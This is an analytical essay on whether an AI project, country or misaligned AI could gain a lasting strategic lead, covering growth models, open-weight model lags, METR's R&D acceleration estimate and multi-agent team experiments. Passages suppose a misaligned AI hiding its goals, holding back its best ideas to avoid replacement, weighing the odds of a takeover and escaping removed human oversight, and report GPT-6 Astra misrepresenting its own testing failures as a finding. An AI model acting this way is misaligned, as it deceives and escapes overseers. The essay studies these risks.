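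This weakens the claim that merging cures an inability to absorb knowledge. A thousand copies of Kasper's engineers could have shared every observation of Canon's aligner, judged it by the same wrong standards and agreed that Canon had copied Kasper. The firm also could not rely on copies to check one another's work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can all fail at once on the same input, even though using several looks like a safeguard.

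Shared blind spots do less harm where the work reveals mistakes. A thousand copies of an AI can try a thousand ways of making a program faster, run them all and keep the best, even if every copy would have guessed wrong about which would be fastest. A takeover would offer fewer chances to test ideas this way. If the copies misjudged how a government would respond to their first open move, they would probably all make the same mistake, and they might not get a second try.

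### Suppliers, rivals and owners

Patel also considers whether the first fully automated firm would absorb the whole economy. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because arranging every piece of work on the open market costs too much, and that they grow as organizing work internally gets cheaper. Copies would communicate with each other very easily, so automated firms could become enormous. But Patel thinks one firm would not necessarily take over everything, because a firm's internal plans can drift from reality, and profits and losses provide a slow but unbiased check on them.

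Coase's argument compares the cost of doing something inside a firm with the cost of buying it from another firm. If AI agents could find suppliers, negotiate contracts and check deliveries, buying from other firms would get cheaper too. The automated firm might then keep buying from suppliers instead of doing the work itself, and depending on them would limit how much of its progress it could compound.

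Its rivals could also automate. The table lists advantages over human firms, and a firm that gets them first will keep them only until its rivals have them too. GE might have beaten EMI even if copies had run both companies, because GE would still have had the hospitals' trust and the larger service network.

Patel expects one conflict of interest to get worse. The AIs running the firm would know everything about it, while its shareholders would know "roughly nothing". Removing divided loyalties inside the firm also helps whoever the AIs actually serve. If the AIs were misaligned, they would benefit because the human managers who might have noticed something wrong would be gone. If they were loyal to the company's leaders, those leaders would have a workforce that never refused an order.

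### An AI with no old business to protect

Seagate's reluctance to sell smaller drives was part of a wider pattern. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) modelled the decisions of disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998 to measure how much of this pattern came from incentives. Established firms had lower costs than newcomers and good reason to move before rivals could enter the market. But a new drive would take sales from their old ones, and this accounted for at least 57% of the gap in innovation between them and the newcomers. The estimate covers only one industry and depends on Igami's model, but it suggests that much of the gap had little to do with ability.

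A misaligned AI would have no existing products to sell, so it would have no reason to drop a promising project because existing customers wanted something else. It might not need customers for the project at all. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, where he describes advanced AI as a new intelligent species rather than a product. He compares an AI with ambitions of its own to Jeff Bezos, who by his account founded Amazon to pay for rockets and now spends about $2 billion a year on them. An AI could similarly earn money from ordinary work and spend it on something no customer had asked for.

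Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is far ahead of everyone else and values sharing its technology and trading at 10 units, but taking over the universe at 1,000. He thought it would have a strong incentive to take over. Hanson replied that an AI that sees itself in a total war will fight rather than trade, but that Yudkowsky had not shown why an AI would see itself that way. The incentive also depends heavily on the values chosen. If failure is worth nothing and the AI cares only about its average result, it should try to take over whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If it valued peaceful trade at 500 instead of 10, it would need a chance above 50%.

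Even an AI with a strong incentive to take over might be unable to do it. EMI had no X-ray business to protect, so it was free to pursue the CT scanner, but it also had no X-ray sales force, and it lost to a company that had one. Because a newcomer has no existing customers, it avoids Christensen's problem but runs into Teece's. A misaligned AI would be an extreme newcomer, since it would have almost no resources of its own as well as no existing commitments to hold it back.

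An AI might also have more to protect than the argument assumes. If it hides its goals, it has to keep its users satisfied, because they may replace it if its work gets worse. Recursive self-improvement could also be risky for an AI that doesn't know how to pass on its goals, because a more capable successor with different goals might take its place. Such an AI has a reason to hold back its best ideas, much as an established drive maker had a reason to delay a product that would replace its old ones.

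An AI company is closer to Seagate's position. It has paying customers, and a chip serving them can't run experiments at the same time, so its managers have to choose between the business that supports the company now and research that may be worth much more later. They are less likely than Seagate's managers to underestimate the new technology, though, because their investors are already paying for it.

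## How long a lead lasts and whether it compounds

An AI company that gives up sales to do more research gains only if its rivals take long enough to catch up. Hanson would expect them to catch up fairly soon, while Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI might leave them behind for good. A third position is that whether they catch up depends on which feedbacks are active, and a few simple models help show how strong these would have to be for a lead to last.

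### A hoard of secret ideas

Christiano expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many competitors advancing together. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that forecast for the sake of argument. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

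Kokotajlo's evidence was military history. He borrowed Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Ships improved just as quickly. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world at several points in the last 300 years, though no country ever got that far ahead of the other great powers. If progress runs ten times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it runs a hundred times as fast, a lead of just under four months should be.

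The comparison with Germany overstates an AI project's advantage. By 1939 Germany had 30 years' worth of new ideas, factories, aircraft and trained crews. A laboratory three years ahead in a fast-moving world would have the ideas, but it might not have had time to build anything with them.

Kokotajlo thought a project could keep its lead because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not work 10 or 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but far more leaks from a whole economy than from one laboratory. The project also wouldn't have to sell its secrets to survive, since investors and parent companies already tolerate years of losses. In his example, the leader starts a year ahead, and spying and sales cut the lead to six months. He equated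 those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the old pace they would equal only 5 to 50 years.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead in ideas with a clock-time lead, which is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's current position. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress everywhere then speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years to gain those 300.

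The leader speeds up too. If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the clock-time lead would stay the same. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

In practice, projects learn a great deal from one another, and the leader might make only a tenth of all progress. The follower would then gain, say, 1,000 public ideas a year, while the leader gained the same 1,000 plus 111 of its own. After a year the leader would have 411 secret ideas and a clock-time lead of 0.41 years. At that rate it would need 24 years to rebuild the three-year lead it began with. The leader's share of progress makes a large difference:

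| Leader's share of all progress | Secret ideas it adds each year | Years to rebuild a three-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 24 |
| 30% | 429 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2.7 |

These figures assume that the pace stays constant and that no secret leaks or gets rediscovered. Kokotajlo guessed that a project with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. That seems too optimistic given the numbers in the table, unless the secret ideas also speed up the leader's research. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Engelbart, whose team could compound only the small part of its progress that it made itself.

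The correction damages Kokotajlo's case less than it first appears to. By his own rule, the lead a project needs, measured in years, shrinks as progress speeds up. Thirty years at 100 ideas a year and three years at 1,000 a year both produce 3,000 ideas. A leader with 300 secret ideas therefore has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the acceleration. Faster progress neither helps nor hurts that leader, whereas the original argument relied on faster progress to make an existing lead ten times as valuable.

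When a commenter asked whether the advantage should depend on ideas rather than time, Kokotajlo agreed that a better model would probably work that way. How long a lead needs to be may depend on the kind of advantage. Someone who knows of a flaw in every rival's software can use it immediately, so a lead of a few weeks might be enough. But if research speeds up tenfold and construction doesn't, a lead of 0.3 years will end long before a new fleet or chip factory is ready.

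### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could get a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, and growth itself might accelerate. Most economists don't expect this, as Davidson acknowledges. If it did happen, he suggests that output might follow this equation:

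Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start and t is the number of years since then. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose one country produces 60 units, the rest of the world produces 40, and k is 0.001. The leader initially grows at 6% a year and the others at 4%. The leader's share of world output rises from 60% to 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15, and 98% after 16 and a half. Shortly after that, the equation gives infinite output, so growth would have to hit physical limits first. Davidson's argument requires only that those limits are far enough away for the leader to pull ahead.

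The equation applies to groups of countries that trade with each other as well as to single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar gain would bring the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

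No country makes everything it needs, as Hanson stressed in "Dreams of Autarky". If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover how to make the machines that ASML, a Dutch company, sells to chip factories. But the rest of the world would suffer too. If every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of the total and could outgrow the others. It might also avoid most of the damage by withdrawing gradually.

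Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan and later China grew so fast in the 20th century by copying. Announcing a result can also help rivals. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing to answer, which made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart, much as GE learned from EMI's scanner.

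Selling AI abroad would spread the technology further. An AI that can design better machines is most valuable where there are factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, for instance, and the improved machines would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales, which Davidson thinks would take a large, coordinated effort. He considers such an effort most likely if the United States and its allies expanded today's restrictions on chip exports to authoritarian countries, though a small group that had seized power might also try.

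Forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else is also politically difficult. If 51 of 100 people with equal wealth can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone invited to join the first bloc has reason to worry about being left out of the second. A single country has less to fear because its government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away.

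Kokotajlo replied in the comments that diffusion would be too slow to matter. If one country were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AIs would replace the people who now know the secrets.

Davidson answered that the foreign engineers would have AI too, so copying would also speed up. Both could be right, depending on how good the followers' AI is. In his earlier correction, Kokotajlo assumed that everyone's progress accelerates together. If the leader accelerates alone, the follower still gains 100 ideas a year while the leader gains thousands, and the clock-time lead grows.

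They also disagreed about how fast a leader could turn better AI into factories and robots. Davidson estimated that physical capital would at first take about a year to double. At that rate, a country with 5% of the world's physical capital and a six-month lead in AI would have about 7% by the end of the lead, compared with about 77% if its capital doubled every month, assuming that the rest of the world hardly grows. Davidson conceded that such a lead would be much more dangerous with monthly doubling, but he doubted that physical production would speed up so soon. He also expected companies like ASML to demand a large part of the gains, since they could wait six months and sell to a rival.

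A temporary economic lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim new resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so most of it is still unclaimed. A country that produced 90% of world output and used its lead to take 90% of the solar system's resources could keep that share after others caught up in technology.

### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, which he treats separately. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, puts both into one model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening an early lead, so the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time.

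The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware:

- Technology: Δẋ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)
- Deployment: Δż = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)
- Hardware: Δḣ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

A dot over a letter means its yearly rate of change. The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of zero means the two blocs are level, and doubling a gap turns, for example, a twofold lead into a fourfold one.

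| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δx | The gap in the quality of technology |
| Δz | The gap in how widely each bloc wants to use AI in its economy |
| Δh | The gap in hardware for running AI |
| Δy | The gap in income per person. If investment adjusts quickly, it is Δx plus the smaller of Δz and Δh |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware |
| λx, λz, λh | How each gap affects its own growth. A negative value means that the gap tends to close by itself, for example through copying |
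| β | How much the leader's technology improves because it uses AI more widely |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment |
| μ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware |

The τ term is zero unless the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. A λx of −0.14 means the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. This number combines how much knowledge leaks and how well the follower can absorb it, which Cohen and Levinthal treated separately. A positive λx means a better AI helps the leader extend its technological lead, as in an intelligence explosion.

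Once the head starts have faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps in technology and deployment tend to close by themselves, at rates given by λx and λz. But better technology leads to wider use, and wider use leads to better technology, which tends to widen the gaps. If λx and λz are both negative, the gaps close when λx·λz − β·ρ is positive and widen when it is negative. If λx is positive and λz is negative, the expression is always negative, so the gaps widen.

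Sytsma gives example values for four scenarios. The last column applies a different test, λx·(λh + μ) − β·μ, which replaces the first when hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly:

| Scenario | λx | λz | β | ρ | Result with plentiful hardware | Result with scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | +0.0575 | +0.0595 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.0575 | +0.005 |
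| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.77 | −0.07 |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

In the scaling wall scenario, rivals catch up quickly and the leader learns little from using AI, so its lead disappears. In the development flywheel scenario, rivals catch up almost as quickly, but the leader learns so much from deployment that the gap widens anyway. A lead can therefore compound without recursive self-improvement.

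The stable gap results from a hardware bottleneck. With plentiful hardware, β·ρ is 0.08, which exceeds λx·λz at 0.0225, and the gaps would eventually double about every five years. But the leader runs short of hardware, so it can't use AI as widely as it wants or learn as much from using it. It can get further ahead only by earning more and buying more hardware. With λh at −0.15 and μ at 0.05, that loop is slightly too weak to overcome the forces that close the gap. The gap takes about 32 years to halve, so it looks almost steady over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates.

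A small increase in μ, from 0.05 to 0.07, upsets this balance and makes the result negative, though the gap would then widen very slowly. Sytsma chose the range for μ to represent spending of 0.3% to 10% of national output on AI infrastructure, and the world's spending on cloud computing in late 2025 was near the bottom of that range. A bottleneck also slows the development flywheel but can't stop it, because a rich enough leader can buy its way past the shortage. The gap then doubles every four or five years instead of about once a year. This is Teece's point about complementary assets on a larger scale, since scarce hardware protects a leader that can buy more of it than anyone else and restrains one that lacks it.

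### What the simulations can and can't tell us

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps closed in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the leader's head start (3 to 24 months) and whether investment adjusted quickly or slowly. In 39% to 62%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which is equivalent to growing about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs, the gaps were widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

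A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but barely changed how often the gaps closed. Slower investment did more to delay extreme gaps than to prevent them. The feedbacks mainly determined whether a lead compounded, and the head start mostly affected how far it had compounded by year 20.

Much of the divergence comes from the range Sytsma chose for λx, so it would be a mistake to read these shares as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so more than 60% of the draws were positive, and a positive λx makes the gap widen whenever hardware is plentiful. Sytsma set the upper limit by assuming that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would survive copying. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2, and about 40% of draws would be positive. For β and ρ, Sytsma used ranges from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence to narrow them.

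About three-quarters of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. In nearly all of those exceptions, the leader was turning higher income into more hardware. The development flywheel alone produced only two cases out of 4,000, because a leader that deploys AI so quickly usually runs short of hardware.

The type of feedback also affects how well a follower can still respond. Sytsma tested a response in which the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, then restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and makes it harder for the leader to expand. The strongest version of this response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where λx was negative, but in only 12% of those where it was positive. Acting earlier generally worked better.

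The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that it reliably does what its owners want, so it can't represent a misaligned AI acting for itself. The parameters also stay fixed for 20 years, whereas a real follower might copy more intensively as it fell further behind.

A large economic lead also doesn't guarantee control, as Sytsma points out. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, made the same objection to Davidson's essay. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A country with a large enough technological lead might eventually find a way to disarm its rivals, but neither growth model describes the further advance this would require.

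### How far apart developers were in late 2026

The lag between proprietary models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score and found when a publicly available proprietary model first matched it. The research group Epoch AI compares the two kinds of model on its own index, which combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares them by the length of tasks they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 tests, eight of which use non-public questions.

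| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, an American model, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
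| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The lag fluctuates as new models come out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4, and its lag grew by a day each day after that. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. The average lag has been fairly steady, however. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI put it at three months, only one month less than the more recent figure.

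The difference between public and private tests suggests that the shorter estimates understate how far open-weight models lag. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so a lag of eight to ten months may be more accurate for unfamiliar work. All of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

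A lead of three to ten months overlaps with the lower part of Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years. But his rule requires a lead equivalent to 30 years at the Industrial Revolution's pace. Progress would have to be 36 times as fast as it was then for ten months to be enough, and 120 times as fast for three months. These lags are also only for developers who give their models away. The leader would have to stay ahead of its commercial rivals too, and the closest of them may be less far behind.

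### A faster leader and faster followers

A lead may grow if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. The best evidence on a leading company's speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models.

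METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.9 on the index METR used, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

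In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

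If METR is right, AI is now speeding up its own development, but this doesn't make λx positive in Sytsma's model, because λx describes the gap between a leader and a follower. If the follower's AI gives its researchers the same help, both accelerate and the gap need not compound. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which might suggest that Anthropic had sped up more than others. METR offered two other explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

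The lag of open-weight models gives a rough check on whether followers sped up along with the leaders. Suppose these models were three months behind in October 2025, and the leading companies then doubled their pace for a year. Open-weight developers would now be seven and a half months behind if they had kept to the old pace, but only a month and a half behind if they had doubled theirs too. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind at release, and Epoch AI's average lag since January is four months. Both figures suggest that the best followers sped up considerably, though Amazon Ergo's six-month lag fits a much smaller increase. The check is rough because METR also examined models that Anthropic had not released.

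Mozilla's figures are even more favorable to the followers. The length of task that open-weight models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, since copying gets harder as a follower runs out of things to copy. Mozilla also says the gap "resets every release cycle".

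Followers can keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Forethought points out that a company makes this possible when it sells access to its model over the internet, because customers can collect the answers and train on them. Followers can also copy training methods, which Davidson credits for much of DeepSeek-R1. They still need chips and skilled staff to use either. None of the measured lags separates the effect of distillation from that of copied methods or followers' own research, so they can't show how far behind open-weight models would be without distillation.

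That uncertainty matters because a leader can stop distillation of its best model by not selling it, but it can't take back a method it has already published. The measured lags come from a period when the leading companies were selling many of their strongest models. A company that kept its next model to itself might stay ahead for much longer than four months. But it would also lose both the income that could pay for hardware and the lessons it could learn from customers, which are μ and β in Sytsma's model. Secrecy would help the company overall only if it slowed rivals more than it slowed the company.

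## Do workforces of AI agents escape the frictions of firms?

A company that keeps its best model to itself can put thousands of copies to work on research. How much it gains depends on how well the copies work together. Patel expects an automated firm to share knowledge and coordinate far better than a human one. No such firm exists yet, but economists have a theory of why human firms struggle with both, and researchers have begun to test teams of AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages, to complete a task.

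### Hayek's knowledge problem

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could know enough to run an economy well, because much of what people know is local, soon out of date, or hard to put into words. He concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions. The same problem arises inside a large company, whose headquarters can't know everything its branches know.

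Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether AI changes this. In their model a headquarters deals with two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain, and the question is who should own the cafés. The answer depends partly on λ, the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. It also depends on α, a number from 0 to 1, which is the share of the value of that effort that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is more efficient if

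λ > 1 + 3α

Joint direction has to make a manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable if she could get 20% of the value alone, and more than 2.5 times as valuable if she could get half.

This condition assumes that headquarters can use the cafés without relying on what the managers know, but in Hayek's case it can't. An oven is worth little to headquarters without somebody who knows what the neighborhood likes to eat, so headquarters gains nothing by owning it. A manager who owns the oven has more reason to learn about the neighborhood, so in this case the managers should own the cafés.

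AI could tip the balance towards the center through two channels. The first is codifying knowledge. AI can learn from sales records or from transcripts of experienced workers, and turn what used to be tacit into something headquarters can store and copy. Once the knowledge can move, the condition above applies again. The second channel is processing more information. Even if headquarters received every report, nobody there could consider them all. If a chain has N cafés and headquarters can keep track of K of them, the condition becomes

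λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can follow ten cafés needs a λ above 12. One that can follow 50 needs about 2.4, and one that can follow all 100 needs 1.2. Patel's AI chief executive can take in the whole firm, so K equals N.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may be better at a lower λ too. Some of the shift happened long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

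Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe conditions that favor local decisions. Rare situations leave little data for AI to learn from. A drone in combat may need to react faster than a message can reach it. Local decisions can also work better in turbulent periods. Laws may require a person to decide. Even AIs can't write contracts that cover every contingency, so whoever is at the scene may need authority to handle surprises.

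The managers in this model work harder when they own something. An AI copy that shares headquarters' goals would not need that incentive, so the model probably understates the case for central control of a loyal AI workforce. But the model assumes that AI has already moved the knowledge to headquarters. Current agents mostly pass knowledge to each other in written messages, much as people do, and experiments show that they often do it badly.

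### When more agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked either as a single agent or in one of four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and the system puts their answers together without checking them.
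- Centralized: one agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- Decentralized: the agents debate with one another.
- Hybrid: one agent is in charge, but the others can also talk among themselves.

A team got the same total computing budget as a single agent, so the experiment was a bit like comparing the output of four people working two hours each with that of one person working eight.

| Tasks | Worst team compared with a single agent | Best team compared with a single agent |
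|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line computing tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The average effect was almost zero (−0.3%). Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did anything useful. The team also used much of its budget on messages.

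Those messages bring Hayek's problem back. A single agent has everything it has read in one memory, whereas team members have to compress what they know into messages, and some of it gets lost. Centralized teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, and hybrid teams six times as many. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns for a team of n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

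Going from five agents to ten roughly triples the number of turns, to about 157, compared with seven for a single agent. This growth is not a reliable guide to how thousands of agents would work, because no team in the experiment had more than nine, and a large workforce would not have every agent talk to every other.

Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks. This is the best-supported result in the paper, and it suggests one way coordination problems shrink as models improve. A model that can do the whole job doesn't need to coordinate with others. But then copies of it add little to that job, so a firm has to find other jobs for them.

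Checking made a difference, as independent teams failed 63% of tasks, compared with 54% for centralized teams and 53% for single agents. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold, but that figure is an estimate of wasted work based on the agents' logs, not a count of wrong answers.

Mixing different models could reduce any mistakes that copies of one model share, but when Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research, the variety did not consistently make up for including weaker models. The centralized teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, and the decentralized ones scored 2 points higher.

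These results come from comparisons with equal budgets, but a company with spare computers would give additional agents an additional budget. It could then get more done overall even if each agent became less efficient. Extra computers help much less if the steps have to happen in order.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tried larger teams, of up to 32 agents, on eight web applications. The title refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which Fred Brooks warned that adding programmers to a late software project can make it later. Each agent used the fewest tokens (pieces of text) in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This is weak evidence that eight is the best size, because an agent can use few tokens by doing very little, and token counts don't show whether the application worked. A more persuasive argument for smaller teams is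 that the number of pairs of agents that might need to talk rises from 28 in a team of eight to 496 in a team of 32.

Wu and colleagues then put a coordinator in charge and restricted who could talk to whom. Quality and token use were about the same as in rival systems, but the work took longer. This trade-off is common in human companies, where a manager who has to approve everything saves a lot of meetings but delays everyone's work.

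### Failures without office politics

The experiments suggest that some failures people blame on office politics can happen without it. That would weaken the strongest argument for AI workforces, which is that they would be free of careerism and divided loyalties.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of AI teams at work, drawn from seven popular multi-agent systems. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: bad team design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking. They argue that better models alone won't solve this, because organizations of capable people also fail when their structure is bad. That is plausible, but their agents ran on models from the GPT-4 era, so the failure rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

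*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, agents criticized one another's forecasts until a minority with the correct view gave it up. In another, each agent passed its work to the next, and the team produced a confident forecast even though no agent had checked whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence.

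Unlike Putin's officers, these agents had no careers to protect, yet they also conformed and passed on unfounded confidence. Removing self-interest would remove one cause of bad reports, but evidently not all of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* similarly argues that teams of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, and may do so more often.

Such failures can also be hard to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that failed runs often finished without an error message. When several AI models tried to diagnose these failures, they disagreed. Human managers face silent failures too, but they can at least ask an employee who saw something odd. If a misaligned AI worked through copies of itself, a silent failure could leave its plan depending on work that no copy had done.

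### AI on real work in 2026

Benchmarks usually consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so they may miss the parts of a job that cause friction. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own employees' work. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to get agents to do his job, and they failed every task (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). By October, Epoch had expanded the test to six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

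*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how well AI models did Epoch's work, graded by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A careless human researcher could also leave too little room, but a colleague would probably have caught the false finding.

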